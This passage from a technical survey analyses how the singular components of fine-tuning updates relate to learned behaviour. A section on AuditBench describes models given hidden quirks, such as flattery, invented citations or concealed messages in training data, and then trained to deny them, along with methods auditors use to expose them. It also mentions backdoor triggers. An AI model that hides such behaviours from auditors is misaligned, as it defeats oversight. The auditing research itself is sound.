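3. Build four models: the base model, the full fine-tuned model, the base model plus the head, and the base model plus the tail.
4. Score all four on the same questions with the same settings.

With LoRA, the matrix to decompose is the scaled product ΔW = sBA, where s is the adapter's scaling factor. Decomposing A or B alone would not give the update's directions, because many different pairs of A and B have the same product. Zhang and colleagues turn a part U_cΣ_cV_cᵀ back into an adapter by setting B_c = U_cΣ_c^(1/2) and A_c = Σ_c^(1/2)V_cᵀ. The new adapter needs a scaling factor of 1, since Σ_c already contains s. If s was 2 and the software applies it again, the head is added at double strength, and the effect of this error could be mistaken for a finding about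 the head.

After full fine-tuning there is no adapter, so the experimenter adds the head directly to the weights. This addition should use 32-bit precision, because bf16 would round away many of the small changes. With or without an adapter, loading the head and tail together should reproduce the full model's scores. If it doesn't, something other than the split has changed.

The tail-only model is also the full model with its head removed, because W_base + tail = W_tuned − head. Likewise, the head-only model is the full model with its tail removed. Two models are therefore enough to test the effects of keeping only the head, removing the head, keeping only the tail, and removing the tail.

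| Model | Question about the head | Question about the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Tail-only | Necessity: does the behaviour go? | Sufficiency: does the behaviour appear? |
| Head-only | Sufficiency: does the behaviour appear? | Necessity: does the behaviour go? |

An update can also be split along directions other than its singular vectors. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning, and splits each adapter's ΔW into its projection onto a set of "persona" directions and the remainder. The design includes the full adapter, each of the two parts, and the full adapter minus a random component the same size as the persona part. The basic four-model comparison lacks this last control, so it cannot show whether removing any equally large component would have had the same effect.

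### Two preference-trained models, taken apart

Zhang and colleagues applied the head and tail split to two DPO runs from one base model. Run-Direct trained mostly on short tasks such as extracting a value or doing a simple calculation. Run-Deliberate trained more on multi-step tasks. Both used rank-64 LoRA, and the team put the 16 strongest components of each matrix in the head and the other 48 in the tail.

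A program generated the tasks and checked the answers. The in-distribution (ID) questions resembled the run's training data, the out-of-distribution (OOD) questions required skills beyond those in that data, and the trap questions were written to catch shortcuts and overthinking. Each set had a standard and a reworded version, giving six accuracy scores.

| Questions | Base | Direct, full | Direct, head-only | Direct, tail-only | Deliberate, full | Deliberate, head-only | Deliberate, tail-only |
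|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.161 | 0.226 | 0.007 | 0.157 | 0.210 | 0.026 | 0.159 |
| ID reworded | 0.128 | 0.229 | 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.249 | 0.060 | 0.131 |
| OOD | 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.013 | 0.175 | 0.083 |
| OOD reworded | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.144 | 0.041 |
| Trap | 0.329 | 0.506 | 0.212 | 0.319 | 0.460 | 0.454 | 0.299 |
| Trap reworded | 0.255 | 0.494 | 0.051 | 0.259 | 0.538 | 0.445 | 0.265 |

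The team interprets the head as the part that "carries the dominant endpoint effect induced by the training distribution", while the tail is weak on its own. They acknowledge that the head's effect is not always an improvement. They call the Run-Direct head brittle, but note that the Run-Deliberate head beats both the base and the full model on OOD questions. They conclude that the split is functional and not merely descriptive.

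### The head is necessary but not sufficient

To compare whole profiles, the team takes the mean absolute difference between two models' six scores. They report this distance for some pairs, and the others can be calculated from the table above.

| Distance between | Run-Direct | Run-Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Tail-only and base | 0.0045 | 0.0087 |
| Base and full | 0.102 | 0.111 |
| Head-only and base | 0.111 | 0.119 |
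| Head-only and full | 0.205 | 0.125 |

Removing the head returns both models almost exactly to the base model's scores and eliminates the gains on ID and trap questions, so the head is necessary for those gains.

The head alone is not sufficient to reproduce the trained behaviour. Across these six scores, the head-only model is twice as far from the full model as the base model is in Run-Direct, and slightly further in Run-Deliberate. In Run-Direct the head-only model scores below the base model on every measure, and its ID accuracy falls from 16 per cent to under 1 per cent.

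As the team says, the head accounts for a visible change from the base model, but this change differs from the one training produced. The trap questions in Run-Deliberate are a partial exception, with the head recovering 95 per cent of the gain in the standard wording and 67 per cent in the reworded form. However, the same head loses most of the base model's ID accuracy, so it is not enough to reproduce the rest of what the run learned.

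The table also contains a result about the tail. Taking the tail out of the full Run-Direct model moves its scores by 0.205, about twice as far as taking out the head. The tail is therefore necessary too, and like the head it is not sufficient. Its effect depends on whether the head is present:

| Score | Tail added to base | Tail added to base + head |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, ID | −0.004 | +0.219 |
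| Direct, trap reworded | +0.004 | +0.443 |
| Deliberate, OOD | −0.003 | −0.162 |

The columns differ by a factor of 50 or more, but they would match if the two parts acted independently. A sum of separate contributions, as in the first-order formula, therefore cannot describe these accuracies, possibly because the parts trained together. Each layer's tail adjusted to activations that the heads of earlier layers had changed, and it may correct side effects that exist only when those heads are present.

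Part of the interaction could come from the way accuracy is measured. An answer counts as right or wrong, so a small push towards the right answer changes accuracy only when the model is already close to giving it. The log-probability of the correct answer would change either way. If the tail also had almost no effect on this log-probability when added to the base model alone, but a large effect when added with the head, the interaction would come from the model rather than the scoring.

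The necessity result has a different weakness, because the head and tail were not matched in energy and the team does not report how the energy divides between them. Removing the head may have restored the base model's behaviour because of what those directions do, or because little of the update was left. In a smaller reference run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, also with rank 64, the largest singular value ended at 0.0170 and the next at 0.0069, so the strongest component had about six times the energy of the second. The median effective rank was still 42 out of 64, so the weaker components were substantial too.

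### Exchanging heads between runs

The team also combined the head of each run with the tail of the other. Placing B_head and B_tail side by side and stacking A_head on A_tail gives an adapter whose factors multiply to exactly the sum of the two parts.

| Distance from | Deliberate head + Direct tail | Direct head + Deliberate tail |
|---|---|---|
| Head-only model of the head's run | 0.032 | 0.034 |
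| Full model of the head's run | 0.108 | 0.183 |
| Tail-only model of the head's run | 0.119 | 0.104 |
| Head-only model of the other run | 0.148 | 0.145 |
| Full model of the other run | 0.133 | 0.187 |
| Tail-only model of the other run | 0.126 | 0.112 |

Each mixture is closest to a model from the run that supplied its head. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the head carries "run-level solver bias", meaning a run's characteristic way of approaching problems.

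In both cases, however, the closest model is the head-only one, not the full one. The Direct head with the Deliberate tail is 0.183 from the full Run-Direct model and 0.187 from the full Run-Deliberate model, so it resembles neither. It is nearer to the two tail-only models, which behave like the base model.

The exchange is therefore more informative about the tail than about the head. Adding a head's own tail moves its scores by 0.205 or 0.125, while adding a tail from the other run moves them by only 0.034 or 0.032. The borrowed tail has the same rank and comes from the same kind of training, so restoring the trained behaviour requires the 48 components that were trained with that head. The distances compare accuracies rather than individual answers, so two models that solve different questions could look alike, but this cannot explain the large gaps between own and borrowed tails.

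### Restricting the update during training

Removing part of a finished update does not show whether the model could have learned without that part. Zhang and colleagues tested this by retraining both runs in three versions. After every optimiser step, one version kept only the 16 strongest components of the update, another kept only the rest, and a third kept everything.

| Training | ID | OOD | Trap |
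|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 0.1388 | 0.0675 | 0.2938 |
| Direct, full | 0.2775 | 0.1150 | 0.5063 |
| Direct, head only | 0.1625 | 0.0100 | 0.3050 |
| Direct, tail only | 0.1388 | 0.0675 | 0.2938 |
| Deliberate, full | 0.3250 | 0.0663 | 0.5650 |
| Deliberate, head only | 0.1975 | 0.0225 | 0.3175 |
| Deliberate, tail only | 0.1388 | 0.0675 | 0.2938 |

Training only the head achieved 17 and 32 per cent of the full gain on ID questions and less than 10 per cent on trap questions. The team calls the head "learning-relevant but not learning-sufficient" and suggests that the tail supports learning and preserves breadth.

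These heads, trained without a tail, raise ID accuracy above the base model's, whereas heads trained with a tail that is then removed reduce it to nearly zero. This fits the idea that the parts of a finished update have adapted to each other.

The tail-only result is suspicious because it equals the base model's to four decimal places in all three families and both runs. The procedure may explain this. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to ΔW. The gradient for B is then proportional to GAᵀ, and the gradient for A to BᵀG. After a cut removes 16 components, the rebuilt adapter has 16 columns of zeros in B and 16 matching rows of zeros in A. A column of B gets zero gradient when its matching row of A is zero, and vice versa, so these 16 pairs stop updating. Under plain gradient descent, tail-only training would lose another 16 of the 64 pairs at every step, and the whole adapter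 would be zero after four steps.

Optimisers with momentum can partly refill an emptied slot, so the collapse may not be complete. But if a direction grows enough to join the strongest 16, the procedure deletes it at the next step. Because this stops any direction from becoming strong, the experiment gives little information about what a model can learn through the weaker directions of a normal update.

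Once 48 slots are empty, head-only training is close to ordinary LoRA with rank 16, and Hu and colleagues found that much lower ranks could be enough. Its poor result may come from the low rank, or from rebuilding the factors at every step, which disrupts the optimiser's running averages. Either an ordinary rank-16 run or a run that rebuilds the factors at every step without removing anything would separate these explanations.

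A less restrictive version of the DPO experiment gave a better result. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Every ten steps they replaced the accumulated update to each matrix with its single strongest component, and they left training unconstrained in between. On number puzzles with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and school maths with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the reward during training was clearly lower than in ordinary runs, but accuracy on test questions was only slightly lower. The team infers that the discarded components mostly fit the training set. Safety scores fell markedly, however, so those components had some use. The training method, the tasks and the interval between replacements all differ from the DPO experiment, and any of them could explain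 the better result.

### Heads that work alone

The strongest evidence that the leading directions of a finished update can be enough to produce its behaviour also comes from reinforcement learning. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the strongest component of each matrix's update, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and added it to the base model. For models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered on average about 99 per cent of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. Other training methods gave lower figures. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, as a percentage of the fully trained model's accuracy. DAPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm, and on-policy distillation trains a model on its own answers with feedback from a teacher model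 on every token.

| Components kept | Supervised fine-tuning | On-policy distillation | DPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest one | 2.5 | 56.4 | 62.25 | 100 |
| Strongest 1% | 3 | 64.5 | 71.5 | 100 |
| Strongest 10% | 4 | 71.5 | 74.5 | 100 |
| Strongest 50% | 12.25 | 80.25 | 88.25 | 100 |
| Strongest 90% | 46.75 | 89.25 | 93.25 | 100 |

These percentages give the head credit for what the base model could already do. If a base model solved 60 per cent of the problems and the full model 80, a head with no effect at all would score 75 per cent on this scale. The DPO figure of 62.25 may therefore represent a large part of the gain, none of it, or a loss. A better measure is the retained gain:

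(head-only − base) / (full − base).

The ratio is 0 for a head that leaves accuracy unchanged, 1 for one that recovers the whole gain, and negative for one that lowers accuracy. David and colleagues use the same ratio with held-out loss in place of accuracy.

*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports retained gain for two models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same teacher. One learned by on-policy distillation and the other by supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. The team kept the strongest 1 per cent of components in each attention and MLP matrix's update, then scaled what remained back up to the update's original size. The scores are percentages on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition.

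| Training | Test | Base | Full | Head-only | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | AIME 2024 | 29.17 | 39.38 | 41.46 | 120% |
| On-policy distillation | AIME 2025 | 24.38 | 27.08 | 27.50 | 115% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | AIME 2024 | 29.17 | 38.33 | 1.67 | −300% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | AIME 2025 | 24.38 | 28.96 | 1.46 | −500% |

The 115 per cent figure is imprecise because the total gain on AIME 2025 was only 2.7 points. The difference between the training methods is far too large to be due to chance.

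Both studies amplified the leading components, so it is less certain that the contrast is about where behaviour sits in the spectrum. In the DAPO update that Cai and colleagues measured, the strongest component had 19.3 per cent of the update's norm (the square root of its energy), so restoring the full norm multiplied the component by about five. Ye and colleagues note that without scaling the component would be too small to have an effect. The experiment shows that the component is sufficient to produce the behaviour when amplified about fivefold, but the usual claim is that it is sufficient at the strength it has in the trained model, which the experiment does not show.

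For supervised fine-tuning, the strongest component had 7.7 per cent of the norm, so the multiplier was about 13, and the update's average norm was already roughly a thousand times larger than DAPO's. A change that large could break a model regardless of what the direction represents. Yu and colleagues amplified their heads much less, by a factor of about 2.6 for supervised fine-tuning and 1.9 for distillation in a typical matrix, but the supervised update was 17 times larger relative to the weights. Running the same heads without amplification would show how much of the failure comes from scaling. They also left embeddings, biases and normalisation weights at their original values. Rebuilding the same matrices with all their components would show whether the supervised model also needs those other changes.

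In the reinforcement-learning case, the strongest component is sufficient but may not be necessary. When Cai and colleagues added single components to the base model, the strongest improved reasoning the most, but several others with large singular values also improved it substantially. A model trained by reinforcement learning might therefore keep much of its gain after losing its strongest component, but the team did not test this.

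In one experiment, the base model continued answers from their first 20 tokens, which were written by a model with only the strongest components of the update. Its accuracy approached that of the fully trained model. Most of the gain in this case seems to come from starting an answer differently, after which the base model uses abilities it already had. This likely explains why so little of the update is enough, since the strongest components can trigger the different start without containing the ability that the benchmark measures.

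### Where to cut

The value of k decides what counts as the head, and a fixed k means different things for different updates. Sixteen components are a quarter of a rank-64 LoRA update and 0.4 per cent of an unconstrained update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Researchers have used several rules:

- a fixed number for every matrix, such as the 16 of Zhang and colleagues;
- a fixed percentage of the matrix's shorter side, which for Yu and colleagues gave 16 components in query, output and MLP matrices but 3 in the smaller key and value matrices;
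- every component above the noise edge, which lets the data set the number but depends on how well the random-matrix model fits.

None of these rules guarantees that a behaviour lies on one side of the cut. If a behaviour needs components 10 to 20, a cut at 16 splits it, and neither half produces the behaviour alone. This could explain the interaction in the DPO runs. Repeating the test at many values of k would show whether head-only performance jumps to the full model's level at a particular k or rises slowly, as it did for DPO on MATH-500.

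David and colleagues tested every unbroken range of components in rank-16 adapters, 136 ranges in all. They estimated each component's contribution by comparing ranges that include it with ranges that do not. In their corrupted adapters, they found that the leading components were harmful and the middle ones helpful. Testing a single cutoff could have missed this pattern, because a leading block that contains both kinds would show only their combined effect.

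The studies above truncate each matrix separately. Another option is to pool the components of all matrices and keep the strongest overall. Suppose one matrix's update has singular values 10, 8 and 6, and another's has 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Keeping one component per matrix retains the 10 and the 1. Keeping the two strongest overall retains the 10 and the 8 and drops the second matrix's update entirely. Pooling preserves more energy for the same number of components, but it favours large matrices and those that changed most. In the HuatuoGPT update, where MLP matrices hold most of the energy, pooling could leave out most of the attention changes. If a behaviour depends on a small change in one attention layer, the pooled test would wrongly attribute it to the tail.

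### Lost behaviour or a damaged model

*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of an ablation that breaks the whole model. The researchers decomposed the attention matrices of pretrained models, not updates, and deleted every component above an estimated noise edge, which meant 112,458 components in Mistral-7B. They tested the models on picking the sensible ending of a passage (HellaSwag), answering exam questions (MMLU) and reasoning about everyday objects (PIQA).

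| Model and components deleted | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Mistral-7B, none | 0.814 | 0.627 | 0.823 |
| Mistral-7B, all above the edge | 0.256 | 0.269 | 0.508 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, none | 0.760 | 0.458 | 0.790 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, equally many below the edge | 0.710 | 0.329 | 0.752 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, none | 0.821 | 0.660 | 0.812 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, 7,013 below the edge in value matrices | 0.649 | 0.254 | 0.779 |

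After the deletion, Mistral scored close to chance on all three tests and in every group of exam subjects. Because it lost nearly everything, its low exam scores do not establish that the strong components store exam knowledge in particular. Dewage and colleagues conclude only that these components hold a dominant part of what the model learned.

Even that comparison is loose, because the deletions below the edge matched the number of strong components but not their energy, and the team ran them on LLaMA models, not on Mistral. The last row also breaks the general pattern. Deleting 7,013 weak components from LLaMA-3's value matrices reduced the MMLU score to chance, while deleting 47,676 weak components from its output matrices lowered it only to 0.606.

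PIQA barely changed in the value-matrix case, so that model was not broken in general. All four groups of MMLU subjects fell to about 0.25, which could mean that the model lost factual knowledge or that it lost the ability to answer in the test's format. MMLU is usually scored by the answer letter the model rates most probable, while the other two tests compare the probabilities of whole answers. A model that can no longer connect an answer with its letter would therefore fail only MMLU.

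Ablating an update has an advantage over ablating a whole matrix because the base model gives the expected result. If the removed part carried only the learned behaviour, the ablated model should score the same as the base model on this behaviour and on others. If it scores lower, the ablation has done damage. The tail-only models of Zhang and colleagues don't fall below the base model on any of the six scores, so damage does not explain their loss of the trained behaviour.

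The head-only model in Run-Direct does not pass. The scoring program reads only the text after the marker "FINAL:", so a model that solves a problem but omits the marker gets no credit. The head-only model still answers 21 per cent of the standard trap questions correctly, so it uses the marker at least some of the time. Its near-zero ID scores could mean that it has lost the ability to solve those problems, that it omits the marker, or both. Counting the answers that contain the marker would separate these cases, and measuring perplexity on ordinary text would show whether the model can still write normally.

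Another useful check is to vary the strength of the component being tested. In the corrupted maths adapters of David and colleagues, keeping only the strongest component gave 39.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.6 for the base model. Storing that component at one bit per number gave 81.4 per cent, mostly because this also shrank it. The weaker version therefore left the model at least as accurate as before fine-tuning. If a component is tested at only one strength, a direction that is merely too strong can appear unrelated to the task.

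## Where hidden behaviours, shortcuts and forgetting were found in the spectrum

Some experiments on the spectrum weaken one effect of a training run and leave another mostly intact. Researchers have done this with hidden behaviours, shortcuts and forgetting, and they disagree about which end of the spectrum holds which effect.

| | Hidden behaviours | Shortcuts | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
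| Matrix decomposed | ΔW | ΔW | W_tuned |
| Intervention | Keep only the strongest component | Keep the strongest 5–20% of components | Weaken one strong new direction |
| Effect that remained | Ability to describe a planted quirk | Accuracy | Most of the task accuracy |
| Effect that weakened | Concealment of the quirk | Reliance on misleading cues | Loss of earlier abilities |

### Hidden behaviours: one component names the quirk

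Auditing a model means questioning it and inspecting its internals to find behaviours it hides. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for testing auditing methods. They planted one of 14 quirks in each, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their quirk from 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 showed the quirk. A system prompt then told each model that it was PRISM-4. A second round of training taught all the models not to admit their quirks.

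*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 machine-learning workshop paper, tested whether keeping only the strongest component of each matrix's update would undo the second round. The team added these components to the base model and asked the resulting model 15 general questions inviting it to describe its oddities. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses at the quirk, and another model judged whether any guess was right. Over nine repetitions, GPT-5 named the quirk in 85 to 98 per cent of cases for models trained on documents, but in only 18 to 38 per cent for those trained on transcripts.

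One of the models had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. With its full update, it gave general answers about sometimes hedging too much. With the update cut to rank one, it described a tendency to be too agreeable with users who mention certain professional affiliations.

In a document-trained adapter the team examined, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so a single component held at least half of each one's energy. The team hypothesised that this component holds the quirk and the weaker ones hold the concealment. They call this unverified, although they write in the workshop abstract that "behavioral changes induced by fine-tuning are geometrically concentrated".

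Sheshadri and colleagues trained the quirk as one LoRA adapter, froze it, trained the concealment as another, and summed the two. The update is therefore ΔW = Q + C, where Q is the quirk adapter and C is the concealment adapter. Anyone with both adapters could directly measure how much the strongest direction of ΔW overlaps with Q and with C.

This overlap is hard to predict because SVD may not separate Q and C. Suppose each has only one component, with a cosine of 0.1 between their input directions and also between their output directions. If Q has strength 2 and C has strength 1, the strongest output direction of the sum has a cosine above 0.99 with Q's, so truncating to the top component keeps almost nothing but the quirk. If both have strength 1, the strongest output direction is an even mixture of the two, with a cosine of 0.74 to each.

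The relative size of Q and C may explain part of the difference between the two groups of models. Sheshadri and colleagues used a batch size of 8, so one pass through 40,000 documents takes 5,000 training steps, while one pass through 6,000 transcripts takes 750. The longer training probably produced a larger Q. C also reflects more than concealment, because the second round included 1,000 transcripts that showed the quirk, to stop the model from losing it.

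### Confessing a quirk and having it

The truncation team offers another explanation that does not involve the spectrum. Before the concealment training, document-trained models confessed their quirk in 59 per cent of responses and transcript-trained models in 10.5 per cent, so even perfect removal of the concealment would only restore these rates. The documents state the quirk in words, whereas the transcripts only show it, so a transcript-trained model may have a quirk it cannot describe.

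The average confession rate of 10.5 per cent probably comes from a few models that confess often, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that most transcript-trained models did not confess reliably even before the concealment training. Asking the other models 15 questions would reveal little, although 15 independent answers would include at least one confession 81 per cent of the time if every model confessed at the average rate.

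Conversely, a model may describe a quirk that it rarely shows. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, using prompts meant to trigger their quirks. Only seven showed their quirk in more than half of their answers and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B. The truncation experiment measured whether an investigator could name the quirk, so it shows that the strongest components are enough for a model to describe one. Behavioural tests of the truncated models would be needed to find out whether those components are also enough for a model to act on it.

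The results for individual quirks suggest that this difference matters. Success was high for quirks that show up in almost any conversation, such as deferring to users who are wrong, and low for quirks that need a special context, such as hiding messages in text that the model believes will become training data.

Other methods also reveal quirks without removing any components. Sheshadri and colleagues had a helper model write many varied openings of plain text for the target model to continue outside the chat format. With this tool, their investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, named the quirk in 83 to 87 per cent of runs on document-trained models. The truncation tests used GPT-5 as the investigator, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little. The workshop team also tested a method that amplifies differences between the output probabilities of the fine-tuned model and a reference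 model, and it performed as well as truncation. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains an adapter to make models describe what they have learned, and reports better results than any method in the original AuditBench comparison.

### Several behaviours in one update

The truncation team also tested a model whose developers had trained it to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for numbers with a decimal place, even in advice such as "Do 15.0 push-ups". The stable ranks of this model's update were much higher than those in AuditBench.

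| Components kept per matrix | Biases identified (at most 10) | Answers mentioning reward models | Investigator suspected reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

The team describes this experiment as brief and preliminary. The result fits the idea that an update with many behaviours needs more components. But the investigator had only ten guesses, and without a result for the full adapter, it is unclear whether three correct guesses is an improvement.

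### Controls missing from the truncation experiment

One way to test whether the strongest component has a special role would be to keep only the second-strongest, scaled up to the size of the strongest. If that model named its quirk equally well, the strongest component would not be the only one holding the quirk. If it still concealed the quirk, the team's hypothesis would gain support.

The other run would keep every component but scale the whole adapter down to the size of the truncated one. At a stable rank of 1.5, the strongest component has 82 per cent of the update's norm, so the full update would be multiplied by 0.82. Any weakening of the update might disrupt concealment, in which case this model would also confess.

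The strongest component may partly reflect the base model as well. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how strongly updates respond to each token in the vocabulary. In two unrelated fine-tunes of one base model, neither with a backdoor, similar tokens stood out, with a correlation of 0.78. The paper attributes this to dominant directions that every fine-tune of that base shares. In AuditBench, the strongest components must contain something specific to each quirk, because the investigator could not otherwise have named so many of them. But vague admissions of being too agreeable could fit several of the 14 quirks. Scoring each model's answers against the other models' quirks would show how often such matches happen by chance.

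### Shortcuts: removing the tail

A shortcut is a cue that often accompanies the right answer in training data but is not the reason for it. CivilComments, a collection of online comments, has many toxic comments that mention identity groups, so a model can learn to treat such mentions as a sign of toxicity. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) studied this dataset and three others in which the misleading cue is word overlap. In those three, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP) or whether evidence supports a claim (FEVER).

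They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Gemma-3-1B-IT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each dataset, with three random seeds. Then they kept only the strongest components of every update, reducing the share kept from 90 to 5 per cent. They measured accuracy on a test set balanced between groups, and the accuracy gap between the majority group, where the shortcut helps, and the minority group, where it misleads.

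For each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, Sun and Troitskii report the largest reduction in the gap achieved with a loss of less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. These reductions ranged from 23 per cent for Gemma on MNLI to 68 per cent for the smaller Qwen on CivilComments. In their abstract, they give a reduction of "up to 5×", which would be 80 per cent, but their best reported reduction, 68 per cent, is about threefold.

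These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the best point on each curve was chosen using the same test data that produced the curve. Finding that point also requires knowing which group each example belongs to, although the truncation itself does not.

If the accuracy gap between two groups shrinks while overall accuracy stays constant, the model makes as many errors as before but spreads them more evenly. Suppose that two equally large groups, a majority and a minority, start at 90 and 72 per cent accuracy, an average of 81. Reducing the gap by 68 per cent without changing the average puts them at about 84 and 78 per cent, so the minority group gains as much as the majority group loses. A model that stops using a shortcut should change in this way, but so might one that has only become more or less likely to answer "toxic".

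### How large the tail is

The best results came from keeping 5 to 20 per cent of the components, so the tail in this study is the other 80 to 95 per cent, and it holds much of the energy. In the MLP matrices that Sun and Troitskii examined, it took 73 to 78 per cent of the components to capture 90 per cent of the energy. These spectra are almost as flat as that of a random matrix, which would need about 79 per cent by the Marchenko–Pastur law if it had the shape of an MLP matrix in Qwen2.5-0.5B (896 by 4,864).

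In a random matrix of that shape, the strongest fifth of the components holds about a third of the energy, or a little under 60 per cent of the norm. Truncating an update with such a flat spectrum therefore also shrinks it considerably and brings the model closer to the base model, which never learned the shortcut from this data. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that the reduction in each case may come from selectively removing the shortcut, moving back towards the base model, or both.

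Their controls help to separate these explanations:

- Bottom-k keeps the weakest components instead of the strongest. On CivilComments, accuracy collapsed faster than the gap shrank.
- Random-k keeps a random selection. It did better than bottom-k but worse than keeping the strongest.
- Matched-rank LoRA trains with a low rank from the start, using ranks from 16 to 256. It did not combine the accuracy of full fine-tuning with a small gap at any rank.

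Random-k is the most informative about shrinkage. In the first-order formula, a random fifth of the components has on average a fifth of the total effect, the same as multiplying the whole update by 0.2. The strongest components gave a better combination of accuracy and gap than random ones, so ranking components by strength seems to matter beyond the change in size. But the formula is only approximate for changes this large, so scaling down the whole update would be a better test.

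The LoRA control shows that low rank alone does not remove the shortcut. Sun and Troitskii suggest that LoRA puts the task and the shortcut into the same few directions, leaving no separate tail to remove. Truncating the LoRA updates would test this, but they did not do so.

They also truncated the update in only some of the layers, keeping the strongest 20 per cent of components there and the full update elsewhere. For the smaller Qwen on CivilComments, truncating only the MLP matrices or only the second half of the network achieved much of the reduction that came from truncating every layer. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, truncating any single group of layers did not, so the shortcut's location seems to vary between models.

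### When the shortcut is all there is to learn

In another experiment, Sun and Troitskii added a marker to the start of every negative film review in the training set and to no positive one. Since the marker alone was enough to classify every training review, they expected the model to learn nothing else. In the test set, half of the reviews in each class carried the marker, so it was useless for telling the classes apart.

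| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.88 | about 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuned, strongest 5% of components | 0.87 | 0.04 |

As Sun and Troitskii removed components of the update, accuracy rose and the gap fell until the model was almost back at the base. They had predicted this, reasoning that an update containing only a shortcut has nothing else to preserve. The prediction is not a strong test of their theory, because removing enough of any update returns the model to the base, and on this test set a smaller gap raises accuracy almost automatically.

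In the smaller Qwen, the strongest 20 per cent of components alone produced a gap about 76 per cent as large as in the fully fine-tuned model, so shortcuts do not always depend on the weakest components. The singular values did not show this, because the spectra for the marker data and the four ordinary datasets were nearly identical.

As a working hypothesis, Sun and Troitskii suggest that training puts broadly useful patterns into the strong components and weaker, less consistent ones into the tail. Testing it would require measuring which components respond to the shortcut, rather than inferring this from the effects of truncation.

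### Forgetting: strong directions new to the matrix

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it could do before, an effect known as forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues traced much of LoRA's forgetting to the strong new directions that it adds to the tuned matrix. They call these intruder dimensions and find them in four steps:

1. Compute the SVD of W_base and of W_tuned.
2. Take the ten strongest output directions of W_tuned.
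3. Compare each of them with every output direction of W_base and note the highest cosine similarity.
4. If the highest similarity is below a threshold, such as 0.5, count the direction as an intruder.

Whether a strong component of ΔW creates an intruder also depends on the original matrix. Xie and Alanwar (2026) showed this in *The Intruder Threshold* by adding artificial updates of equal size to about 24 matrices from a Qwen model. An update concentrated in one random direction created an intruder in every matrix once it was strong enough. An update spread over 16 random directions had to be about three times as strong before intruders appeared. Updates along the strongest original directions created none at any strength.

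A direction can also have low similarity to each original direction without being entirely new. An equal mixture of 16 original directions has a cosine of 0.25 with each of them, so it would count as an intruder. *VeFA* (2025) criticises cosine comparisons between individual singular vectors and compares whole subspaces instead.

### Weakening the intruders

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest one in each matrix that had any and multiplied it by a factor λ:

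W = W_tuned + (λ − 1)σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.

Here σᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ come from the SVD of W_tuned. Setting λ = 1 leaves W_tuned unchanged, and setting λ = 0 removes the intruder. They measured forgetting as the increase in loss on text similar to the pre-training data. The table shows percentage changes relative to the unmodified fine-tuned model.

| Model, task and LoRA rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
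|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MNLI, rank 1 | −0.6 | −11.0 | −8.3 | −14.5 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI, rank 8 | −0.2 | −14.5 | −1.9 | −23.1 |
| RoBERTa, QQP, rank 8 | 0.0 | −33.2 | −1.6 | −50.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, maths, rank 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, maths, rank 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, code, rank 16 | −0.1 | −13.2 | −1.6 | −37.5 |

Mild weakening reduced forgetting with little loss of task performance. Stronger weakening sometimes reduced task performance substantially, as in the rank-16 maths model, which lost 15 per cent of its accuracy. Intruders therefore contribute to the task as well as to forgetting. This is clearest in the rank-1 adapter, whose update to each matrix has only one component. Task learning and forgetting cannot be in different components of that matrix's update, but they differ in how they depend on the component's strength.

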